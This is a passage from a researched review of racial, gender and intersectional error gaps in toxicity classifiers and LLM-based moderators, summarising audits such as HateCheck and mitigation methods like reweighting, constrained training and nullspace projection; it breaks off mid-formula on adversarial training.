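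Accuracy explains much of the pattern. BERT had an AUC of 0.94 for hate speech and 0.93 for sentiment, and its ratios on both tasks stayed close to those in the labels. Its AUC was lower for numeracy (0.75) and extraversion (0.65), and its ratios on those tasks moved far from those in the labels. The older network's AUC for hate speech was only 0.81. Models that separate the classes well have few uncertain cases for a threshold to push one way. Anxiety is an exception, with an AUC of 0.74 but a final ratio of 1.04. Some of the most extreme figures in the study are artefacts. The older network's ratio for numeracy was 45, but it seems to have made hardly any positive predictions, so the smoothing constants largely determine the ratio.

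The paper also reports the largest distance between any group's true positive rate (TPR) and the overall TPR. For hate speech, this gap rises from 4 points for gender alone to 11 and then 17 as attributes are added. However, the figures are identical for BERT and RoBERTa, with and without treatment for gender bias, which would be very unlikely if they measured true positive rates. They look more like differences in flag rates that follow from the labels, so they are weak evidence that the models miss more hate speech from some groups. The treatment also left the hate speech ratios unchanged, which is unsurprising because they were already close to 1.

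The study can't answer the question for Black men, because Lalor and colleagues built every comparison around gender. They compared non-white women with white men, and older women with younger men, but did not examine non-white men. A ratio between a protected group and its exact opposite also can't separate an interaction between two identities from the sum of their separate effects. Where the labels are biased, a ratio of 0.97 shows only that BERT's predictions closely matched the biased labels.

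### Classifiers from five datasets on unlabelled tweets

A classifier may behave differently on ordinary tweets than on the corpus it was trained on. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained logistic regressions on five Twitter datasets: the Davidson and Founta corpora, one by Waseem and Hovy, a second by Waseem that feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled, and a harassment corpus by Golbeck and colleagues. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language was, on average, at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned according to Blodgett and colleagues' model.

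| Training data | Predicted label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

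The classifiers predicted negative labels more often for Black-aligned tweets than for white-aligned ones, even when trained on the activists' labels. The only significant exception in the study was "racism" in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which the classifier predicted for 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the figures are flag rates and not FPRs. Black-aligned tweets might contain more language that annotators would call offensive. One can still put a limit on the FPR. A classifier can't correctly flag more than the truly toxic share p, so

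FPR ≥ (flag rate − p) / (1 − p)

The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive. If 3% of tweets in each group were toxic, the FPR would be at least 19.8% for Black-aligned tweets and at most 8.7% for white-aligned ones. If 3% of white-aligned tweets were toxic, equal FPRs would require about 15% of Black-aligned tweets to be toxic. That may be true if profanity among friends counts as toxic, but it is unlikely otherwise.

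To test whether particular words explain the disparity, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same word. The reclaimed form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets. The Davidson classifier flagged over 99% of these tweets in both groups, though it called the white-aligned ones hate speech somewhat more often (64.5% against 57.8%). It also flagged nearly every tweet with a common sexist insult, which appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned and 0.5% of white-aligned tweets. The two words therefore contribute to the gap in flag rates because they appear more often in Black-aligned tweets. But together they can account for at most 3.3 points of the 13.8-point gap, so at least three-quarters of it must come from other features of the text.

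Comparing these ratios with those in the training labels doesn't isolate the classifiers' effect, because the training tweets were selected for abusive terms, the test tweets weren't, and the studies defined dialect differently. The disparity appears to grow with the Davidson corpus, where annotators marked AAE tweets offensive or hateful about twice as often as SAE tweets and the classifier flagged Black-aligned tweets 2.6 times as often as white-aligned ones. With the Founta corpus it appears to shrink, from a ratio of 4.5 in the labels to 2.0 in the classifier's output. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber didn't divide the tweets by gender.

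### Recent measurements by author identity

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the false positive and false negative rates of a toxicity classifier, including prompted language models, separately for text written by Black men and by Black women. The recent evidence covers only dialect, and some of it comes from related tasks.

*How AI Fails* tested toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE. The average "identity hate" scores were 0.046 and 0.005, a large ratio but a difference of only about 0.04. The study's FPR curves assume that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, so they are flag rates too, and the same objection applies.

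Filters can err in opposite directions on the same dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen requests to image generators by giving them the same content in standard English and in dialect. One filter gave harmless requests much higher toxicity scores when they were worded in AAE, with a difference of 0.62 in the paper's leading example. OpenAI's moderation service instead tended to miss harmful requests worded in AAE. Because the content was the same, differences in what the groups write about can't explain these results.

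Emotion detection models show a related pattern. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one model's false positive rate rose from 25% on texts with few features of African American English (AAE) to 60% on texts with many. The best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and joy less often. GPT-4o-mini, a now outdated language model, missed joy in AAE texts at 3.5 to 4 times the rate for standard English. Wrongly detecting anger in AAE could well raise toxicity scores, and it resembles the stereotype of Black men as hostile. But the study didn't separate men from women, so it can't show whether men fare worse.

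Amplification also means something different for prompted models. A developer who trains BERT on the Founta corpus can compare its predictions with the labels it learned from. A general language model has learned from vast amounts of text and many kinds of human feedback, so it has no single set of toxicity labels for comparison. An auditor can still apply the formulas to human labels on the test posts, but the result then describes how the model's predictions differ from those labels, whatever the cause.

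Some auditors avoid having to infer identity by studying people whose identity is public. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes did this in 2021 with prominent American drag queens, and found that a widely used toxicity service scored many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. The same design would work for Black men and Black women in public life, although public figures may not write like other users.

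A quicker first step would be to reanalyse the tweets that Lalor and colleagues used, which already have hate speech labels and photo-based estimates of race and gender. The code and data are public, so researchers could calculate false positive and false negative rates for non-white men, non-white women, white men and white women with little extra work. They could also run a current language model on the same tweets.

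## Errors on text that mentions combined identities

A toxicity classifier can treat groups unequally even when a post gives no clue about who wrote it. If attacks in the training data often contain the word "gay", the word alone can raise a sentence's toxicity score, and the model may flag a harmless sentence such as "I am a Black gay man". The same model may miss an attack on Black women if the attack contains none of the words that usually signal hate.

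### How an identity word becomes a cue

Dixon and colleagues traced the problem in their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. Bayes' rule turns such figures into the chance that a comment containing a given word is toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

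| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |

The association between identity words and toxicity exists in this data, and a model that learns it will make better predictions on similar comments. But the model misclassifies sentences in which only the identity word suggests hostility. Toxic comments also tend to be shorter, so a brief self-description resembles them in both its length and its use of an identity word.

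In this corpus, "black" barely predicts toxicity, so most of the extra score for "I am a Black gay man" would come from "gay". The corpus also contains very few examples of the combination. If the two words occurred independently, about four of the 127,820 comments would contain both. A model's score for "Black gay" therefore depends almost entirely on what it has learned about each word separately.

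A raised toxicity score doesn't always harm the people a comment mentions. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than other comments.

### Two identity words in one sentence

In a simple logistic model, each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of toxicity. Suppose "Black" adds 1.5, "gay" adds 2.0, and replacing "person" with "man" subtracts 0.8:

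| Sentence | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am a person | −2.94 | 5% |
| I am a Black person | −1.44 | 19% |
| I am a gay person | −0.94 | 28% |
| I am a Black gay person | 0.56 | 64% |
| I am a Black gay man | −0.24 | 44% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only "I am a Black gay person", so an auditor who tested each identity separately would find no false positives. The model contains nothing specific to the combination. It just adds the effects of "Black" and "gay" in log-odds. In the last example, "man" cancels enough of the increase to bring the score back under the threshold.

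A neural network processes words together and can learn an effect specific to a combination of words. If "Black gay" appeared mostly in self-descriptions in the training data, the pair might get a lower toxicity score than the two words separately would predict, or a higher one if it appeared mostly in attacks.

Early tests of Perspective found high toxicity scores for combined identities but don't show whether the combination itself raised them. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman", while "I am a man" scored among the lowest. "I am a black trans woman with HIV" scored 77%, so naming more identities didn't always raise the score. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a comment beginning "As a Black woman" scored 32% and the same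 comment beginning "As a French man" scored 3%. Both attributes change at once, so race, gender or the combination could explain the 29-point gap. Scores for "As a Black man" and "As a French woman" would have separated these explanations.

*HInter* (2025) tested language models on tasks other than toxicity detection by changing one or two attributes at a time in their inputs. Depending on the setting, between 6.0% and 9.7% of the original inputs that exposed a bias did so only when two attributes changed together. This is a good reason to test combinations, although two effects that only add up can also produce such cases if their sum crosses a decision threshold.

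### Why attacks on a combined identity may go unflagged

In *Misogynoir*, Kwarteng, Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues (2022) define the term as the anti-Black form of misogyny that Black women experience. The British charity Glitch says in its online safety submission, *How Ofcom can improve Black women and girls' safety online*, that detection efforts concentrate on slurs and explicit hate because these are easiest to find. Misogynoir is often indirect, as when someone criticises a Black woman's tone instead of answering her. A reply such as "Why are you always so angry?" can draw on a stereotype of Black women without mentioning race or gender, and a classifier given only the reply has little information with which to detect this.

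Scoring racism and sexism separately can also miss a post that is probably at least one of the two. Suppose one model scores a post 0.4 for racism and another scores it 0.4 for sexism. Neither score reaches a threshold of 0.5, but if the scores were independent probabilities, the chance that the post is racist, sexist or both would be 64%.

### Swapping the group in a fixed sentence

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test that changes only the group named in a sentence. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 18 kinds of hateful and 11 kinds of harmless statement. Most come from templates such as "I love [group]", filled in with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked every case.

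The harmless statements show how strong the identity cue was in the classifiers of that time. The table gives the share that each one wrongly flagged as hateful:

| Harmless statements | BERT, Davidson corpus | BERT, Founta corpus | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "I live with two [group]" | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Positive, such as "I love [group]" | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Profanity that attacks nobody | 1% | 0% | 2% |

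All three classifiers had learned that swearing isn't necessarily hateful, but none had fully learned this about naming a group. (The Perspective figures use its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5.)

The BERT models also missed more hate against some groups than others. The model trained on the Davidson corpus correctly classified 35% of the 421 template statements about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Only 96 of the 421 statements are harmless, so the model must have missed at least 55% of the hateful ones about women. One possible cause is that Röttger and colleagues merged "offensive" tweets with harmless ones for training. If annotators had tended to label sexist tweets offensive rather than hateful, the model would have learned to classify such tweets as not hateful. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group.

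None of the seven groups is a combined identity. Röttger and colleagues recommend adding some. Their interviewees considered abuse of people with combined identities a neglected part of online hate, and one said, "As a black woman, I receive abuse that is racialised and gendered."

### Four language models on the same templates

Wenchang Wang and Yue Song ran the same test on current language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless, and asked four models for a label and a brief reason. On the whole of HateCheck, all four models scored between 95% and 97% on the usual measure, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates).

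For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for the group in question, then averaged over templates:

Excess error(g) = average of [error(g) − mean error of the other six groups]

Every group appears in the same sentences, so differences in what people write about each group can't affect the result. The table gives the excess false negative rate (FNR) in percentage points, with 95% intervals, and the share of hateful templates on which the classifier's decision depended on which group was named.

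| Model | Women | Immigrants | Verdict depended on group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful statements about women, roughly one in ten. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat templates as independent although some are misspelled versions of others. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses were spelling variants. But the gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek are too large for this overlap to explain.

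The models' stated reasons suggest that they sometimes treated hostility toward women as personal dislike but the same hostility toward other groups as hatred of the group. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When "trans people" replaced "women", Hy4 labelled the sentence hateful, and its reason was "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". An automated search by Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women but caught versions about other groups, and in 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek. A language model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer, but moderators who read these reasons would still see two different standards.

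In some of these templates, the models' answers may be reasonable. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the identity, so swapping the words changes what a reader infers about the speaker's motive. GLM and, in a later test, DeepSeek treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as being about an individual. That reading is defensible under HateCheck's definition, which requires that someone is attacked for belonging to a group. But it is hard to reconcile with the models' other answers, because all four also labelled some purely personal abuse hateful, including "She should be killed", which mentions no group. The defence also doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 missed too.

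Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but the intervals include reductions of up to 3.7 points in one case and 4.1 in the other, so the definition may have helped somewhat. It clearly worsened results for immigrants, whom it doesn't list. Hy4's excess FNR for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations mentioned that omission.

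All four models come from Chinese companies, and three are "Flash" versions. The results don't show how models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would perform.

### Reclaimed slurs

GLM's higher false positive rate for Black people came largely from reclaimed slurs, which account for eight of its 13 false positives. It flagged about 42% of HateCheck's 19 harmless uses of the n-word. The shared templates account for at most five of the errors, too few to establish much of a gap.

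Older classifiers did worse on these 19 sentences. Perspective and the BERT model trained on the Founta corpus flagged all of them. The BERT model trained on the Davidson corpus flagged only two, but it flagged every reclaimed use of three homophobic slurs.

With reclaimed slurs, the identity of the author and the group mentioned both matter, because the same words can be friendly from a Black writer and hostile from anyone else. Chance and colleagues asked their annotators to judge each post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming the opposite. They then measured how far Perspective's identity attack score was, on average, from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported:

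| Slur | Distance if the author belongs to the group | Distance if the author doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word (homophobic) | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word (sexist) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective scored posts containing the n-word much as Black annotators would if they assumed an outsider had written them. All 100 posts scored at least 0.40, so a site with a lower threshold would have flagged every one. The shares for the n-word come from six annotators, so the individual distances are rough, but the difference between 0.42 and 0.14 is large.

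The study covers one slur and one community at a time, and participants who belonged to several communities chose which slur to judge. Of the 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs. Annotators called these posts derogatory in 75% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for the whole set. People as well as software may therefore be especially likely to misread a Black gay man who uses two reclaimed words in one post, though 25 posts can't show this.

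### How to test "Black women" and "Black men"

The same design would work for combined identities. An auditor would fill each template with "Black men", "Black women", "white men" and "white women", then calculate the additive interaction in the errors for each template. Averaging this over the hateful templates would give the interaction for the FNR, and averaging it over the harmless ones would give the interaction for the FPR.

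Using "white women" instead of "women" keeps the sentences the same length and names a race in every version. People would have to check the labels again, because annotators who call a statement about Black women hateful may not call the same statement hateful when it is about white men.

The HateCheck results for women and for Black people don't show what the test would find. If Hy4 misses hostility towards women because it treats "women" as an ordinary description of individuals, adding "Black" might signal that the group is the target and help the model catch more attacks. Or the model might still treat the attacks as personal and miss those on Black women as often as those on women in general.

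Sample size is less of a problem than in audits of real posts, because the auditor writes the sentences and every group gets the same number. If the interaction differed from zero on 10% of templates, the standard error would be 1.8 points for the 325 hateful templates and 3.2 for the 96 harmless ones. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 5 points in the FNR or 9 in the FPR. Detecting 3 points in the FPR would take roughly 870 harmless templates, each a genuinely different sentence.

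### What researchers have measured for combined mentions

In *Centering the Margins*, Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) looked for harm to combined groups without choosing the groups in advance. They represented each of 20,589 comments from Civil Comments by the identities that annotators said it mentioned. An algorithm then picked out the 5% with the most unusual combinations of identities. These outliers mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.53 for the rest.

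Perspective's scores were less accurate for the outliers. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's score and the annotators', was 36% higher for toxicity and 70% higher for identity attacks. The toxicity gap is modest in absolute terms, with a typical error of about 0.21 instead of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A RoBERTa model's error was 2% lower on the outliers.

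Squared error doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. The outliers were also more toxic than other comments, by 40% for general toxicity and 86% for identity attacks, which could itself make them harder to score. Many were unusual because they mentioned a rarely discussed group, such as Hindus, rather than a combination of identities.

The tags also don't distinguish a combined identity, such as Black men or Black women, from two groups mentioned in the same comment. A comment that says "Black people and women vote differently" gets the tags "Black" and "female", just as a comment about Black women does. Someone has to read the comments to tell the two cases apart.

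Research on refusals provides a more direct comparison. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked language models to write harmful material about particular groups. Refusing was the right response, so a low refusal rate meant less protection for the group. They tested 41 single groups, then 24 combinations of the groups with the highest and lowest refusal rates, such as Mexican men and Mexican transgender men. They used 400 request templates for each combination.

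When both groups had high refusal rates, the rate for the combination typically fell between the two, which is lower than simple addition would predict. For example, if a model refuses 50% of requests about American men, 60% about Mexican men and 65% about American transgender men, the additive prediction for Mexican transgender men is 75%. A rate between 60% and 65% would be a negative interaction of 10 to 15 points. The comparison is only approximate because the study's single groups, such as "Mexicans", don't specify the other attribute.

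The refusal rate for American men was close to the lower of the separate rates for Americans and men. When a rarely refused group was combined with women, the rate was close to the higher of the two. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised refusals well above the rate for the nationality or religion alone, and in GPT-4o some combinations also exceeded the rate for transgender people. No single rule for how identities combine fits even this small set. The models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) are now well out of date, and the study crossed gender with nationality and religion but not with race.

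For current guardrails, the main evidence is about single attributes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrail models on sentences from web pages. They also ran four filters of the kind that developers use to clean training data. One of these, the Shutterstock blocklist, simply looks for words on a list of mostly sexual vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, by the group mentioned:

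| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |
| Shutterstock blocklist | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |

These are flag rates among sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, not false positive rates on ordinary text. The blocklist's gaps are proportionally about as large as the guardrails'. A blocklist is unlikely to contain the word "woman", so the sentences about women probably contained more sexual vocabulary, which could also explain much of the guardrails' gap. The same explanation could apply to the most striking result, Llama Guard's 95.9% flag rate for sentences mentioning Central Americans, since the blocklist flagged 99.3% of them.

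There is better evidence that the guardrails flag too much in general. Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure may be lower for typical flagged text. Stranisci and colleagues leave combined identities to future work, but one of their examples is a sentence about a Black woman in the early 1970s who sang about sexual gratification. Automated systems flagged it, but the annotators would have kept it.

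There is little evidence on commercial moderation services. Nakka (2025) evaluated Perspective in research on abuse of American state politicians and found significant discrepancies by gender and by race, but these don't by themselves establish an interaction between the two.

### From test sentences to ordinary posts

If changing only the group's name in a sentence changes the classifier's output, the name must have caused the difference, provided the classifier always produces the same output for the same sentence. Audits of real comments, such as those Borkan and colleagues assembled, can't isolate the effect of the name, because comments about Black men differ from comments about white men in topic, tone and many other ways.

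But the size of the effect in test sentences is a poor guide to the gap on a website. HateCheck's sentences average nine words, so the group's name makes up much of the evidence, and in a longer post other words may outweigh it. The mix of posts matters even more. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless statements about Black people and 42% of harmless statements that contain a reclaimed slur, roughly GLM's rates on HateCheck. The overall FPR would be 5.4% on a site where 1% of harmless posts about Black people contain the slur and 16% on a site where 30% do. An identity swap measures only the part of the gap that doesn't depend on this mix, but a wrongly flagged post is just as much of a problem for its author when a slur caused the error.

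Swapping identities in real posts would make the sentences more natural, but it often changes their meaning. A post about the history of lynching becomes false or strange if "white men" replaces "Black men", and a model that scores the two versions differently may be responding to the change in meaning. Passing the test is also weak evidence of fairness. Röttger and colleagues warn that good results on HateCheck show only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests for. To estimate how often a site wrongly removes posts about Black men, an auditor still needs people to read a random sample of the site's posts.

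## Methods for reducing the gaps

Developers can try to narrow an error gap at any stage from human labeling to the decision to flag a post. The stage determines what they need to know about identity.

| Stage | Method | Group of each training post | Group of each new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reweighting with a small unbiased sample | needed | not needed |
| Training data | Generating examples of small groups | needed | not needed |
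| Training | Constraints, adversarial training, worst-group training | needed | not needed |
| Trained model | Nullspace projection | needed | not needed |
| Decision | Separate thresholds | needed | needed |
| Prompt | FairToT | not needed | only groups named in the post |

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) found relatively few attempts to remove intersectional bias from language models and identified the 2021 study by Subramanian and colleagues as the earliest.

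### Correcting the labels

The most direct remedy is to have suitable panels relabel the posts, but doing this for a whole corpus is expensive. A cheaper approach is to label a small sample carefully and use it to estimate how the labels on the rest are distorted.

Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, do this for datasets with missing examples. They assume that examples with one label have dropped out at a different rate for each group, while all examples with the other label remain. Their illustration is college admissions, where a university never learns how rejected applicants would have done. A toxicity corpus can have a similar hole, because researchers who search for tweets containing profanity miss most harmless tweets, and perhaps a larger share of them for some groups. Applied to such a corpus, the method works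 as follows:

1. Label a small random sample of posts and count the harmless posts per toxic post for each group.
2. Count the same ratio in the large corpus.
3. Divide the corpus ratio by the sample ratio. The result is the share of the group's harmless posts that the corpus retained.
4. Train on the corpus, giving each harmless post a weight of one divided by that share.

Suppose Black authors write nine harmless posts per toxic one in the random sample, but the corpus has only 1.8. The corpus then retained 20% of their harmless posts, and each of these should count five times. For combined identities, Diana and Tolbert calculate the share from the single-attribute groups:

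retained(Black men) = retained(Black authors) × retained(men) / retained(everyone)

If the three shares on the right are 20%, 30% and 40%, the formula gives 15% for Black men, or a weight of 6.7. This avoids estimating a share for every combination, which a small sample couldn't support. But it assumes no multiplicative interaction. If the corpus had kept only 5% of Black men's harmless posts, the right weight would be 20, and the method would undercorrect for Black men, the group with an intersectional bias.

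Diana and Tolbert tested the method on two census datasets and COMPAS, not on text. They deleted positive examples at random rates for each group, but set aside a fifth of the training data as the unbiased sample. Over 100 runs, the reweighted models were about as accurate on the census data as models trained on complete data, and slightly less accurate on COMPAS. Because the deletion rates were separate for each group, the test provides little evidence about data with an interaction.

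The method restores missing posts but doesn't correct wrong labels. If annotators labeled a friendly tweet in African American English as toxic, the tweet stays in the corpus with that label, and the model still learns to treat its wording as toxic.

### Adding examples of small groups

Maronikolakis and colleagues balanced the groups in the training data, which narrowed the gender gap but not the racial one. Developers can also generate synthetic examples for groups that have too few. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) tests this on four datasets, including the hate speech tweets that Huang and colleagues collected. The tweet dataset has 14,171 examples for men but only 3,277 for African American men under 45.

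The researchers first used BERT to turn each tweet into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. To make a new example for African American men under 45, they draw one vector from each of three larger groups (African American men, men under 45 and African Americans under 45), all with the same label, and add them up:

new example = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃

The weights λ are chosen so that the generated examples, taken together, resemble real ones from the small group and the three larger groups. For the negative label, a variant weights each feature instead. A classifier then trains on real and generated examples, with equal numbers from every group.

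Maheshwari and colleagues report smaller disparities on all four datasets, with a small loss of accuracy and no harm to any group. It isn't clear which rate became more equal on the tweets, because they say they measured false positive rates, but their formula gives the true positive rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier flags. Their "African American" group may also include other races, because Subramanian and colleagues describe race in the same dataset as "white or other".

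Borrowing data from larger groups works only if those groups resemble the small one in the relevant way. Wang and colleagues checked this for Black women in census data. A model trained on Black women predicted their long commutes with an AUC of 0.67, while models trained on equal numbers of white women or Black men reached 0.63 and 0.64. Even the best mixture of the other two groups fell short. For predicting public health coverage, however, the best mixture did almost as well as data from Black women. The results are noisy, but the check takes little enough effort that a developer could run it on toxicity data before generating any new examples.

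### Constrained training and nullspace projection

Subramanian and colleagues compared two ways of changing the model itself. They used the English tweets from Huang and colleagues' corpus for which the author's gender, age, location and race were all available. They split these into about 23,000 for training and 5,000 each for development and testing. The base model was a recurrent neural network.

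The first method adds constraints to the training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the most accurate model that also satisfies, for every group g,

γ(g) × |TPR(g) − TPR| ≤ ν

where ν is the tolerance and γ(g) is either 1 or a weight that is larger for groups with few hateful tweets, which makes their limit stricter. The computer alternates between adjusting the model to reduce its errors plus a penalty for each broken constraint, and raising the penalties on constraints that are still broken. Up to 100 rounds produce a series of models with different balances of accuracy and fairness, from which the researchers choose one using the development data.

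Iterative nullspace projection leaves the training alone and edits the result:

1. Train the hate speech model as usual, and record the internal vector from which it makes its decision on each tweet.
2. Train simple linear classifiers to predict the author's group from these vectors.
3. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifiers rely on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, because other directions may still reveal the group. Then train a new final classifier on what remains.

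For a single direction w of length 1, step 3 replaces each vector h with h − (w·h)w. Every tweet then has the value zero along w, so w no longer distinguishes the groups. With 80 groups, each round removes 80 directions, and performance collapsed after four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues therefore removed only the main direction common to the classifiers in each round.

They tried both methods with the eight single-attribute groups, the 16 full combinations and all 80 overlapping groups. The table shows the fairest models that lost at most 5% of performance on the development data. F1 combines the share of hateful tweets that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The violations are distances from the overall TPR, calculated over all 80 groups.

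| Method | Groups used | F1 | Maximum violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 |
| Constraints | 8 | 0.777 | 0.230 | 0.048 |
| Constraints | 16 | 0.772 | 0.254 | 0.063 |
| Constraints | 80 | 0.759 | 0.135 | 0.059 |
| Nullspace projection | 8 | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.079 |
| Nullspace projection | 16 | 0.785 | 0.312 | 0.083 |
| Nullspace projection | 80 | 0.778 | 0.453 | 0.086 |

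Constraints on all 80 groups cut the largest violation from 34 points to 13.5 but lowered F1 by 4.7 points. Constraints on race, gender, age and location separately halved the average violation, leaving it lower than constraints on all 80 groups did. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that adding combined groups improves constrained models only mildly.

That is a fair summary of the averages, but the maximum fell from 23 points with single-attribute constraints to 13.5 with all 80, and from 27 to 15 when the researchers allowed a 10% loss of performance. These figures suggest that constraining combined groups helps the worst-off group considerably, but they may be unreliable because the maximum depends on a single group. If that group had 30 hateful tweets in the test set, its TPR would have a standard error of about 7 points. In the paper's other experiment, which separated biographies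 of nurses from those of surgeons, single-attribute constraints gave the lower maximum (13.4 points against 17.0).

Nullspace projection gave inconsistent results. With all 80 groups, it raised the largest violation to 45 points under a 5% allowance but lowered it to 20 under a 10% allowance. Its advantage is that developers can apply it without retraining the whole model.

Even the best row of the table is little evidence of how often a model wrongly flags posts by Black men. The true positive rate (TPR) measures only how much hate speech a model catches, so a model could satisfy all 80 constraints and still flag far more of one group's harmless tweets than another's. The dataset also codes race only as white or other, so the closest group to Black men is non-white men.

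### When equality comes from making things worse

A gap between two groups can shrink because the classifier improves on the worse-off group or because it gets worse on the better-off group. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, call the second outcome leveling down. In their example, one model has true positive rates of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off group, and another has 65% and 95%. The first model scores better on differential fairness because its groups are closer together, although the second catches more hate speech in both groups.

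The problem is worse for false positives. On the forum with FPRs of 20% and 4%, ε is 1.61. If the classifier wrongly flagged another 20% of each group's harmless posts, the rates would rise to 40% and 24%, and ε would fall to 0.51. Maheshwari and colleagues point out this flaw in Morina and colleagues' version for error rates, and avoid it by comparing success rates.

Leveling down is easy to miss with combined identities because, when there are many groups, the best-off and worst-off ones usually account for a small share of the posts, so overall accuracy barely changes when a model gets worse for them. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that averages the worst-off group's error rate with the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. They suggest giving the error rate three-quarters of the weight when mistakes harm some groups more than others. When they used this measure to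 test popular fairness methods on several datasets, none consistently improved on a simple baseline. Developers can guard against leveling down by publishing each group's error rates before and after applying a fairness method.

### Unlearning which group a comment mentions

Developers can train a model to ignore which identity group a comment mentions. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) trained such a model on 100,000 Civil Comments posts. Their network has a shared part that processes the text, a toxicity classifier on top of it, and further classifiers that predict whether the comment mentions an identity, which kind (such as religion), and which of 24 specific identities.

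Normally, training would adjust the shared part to help every classifier. Adversarial training reverses the sign for the classifiers that predict identity:

change to the shared part = −(learning rate) × (toxicity gradient − λ × identity gradient)

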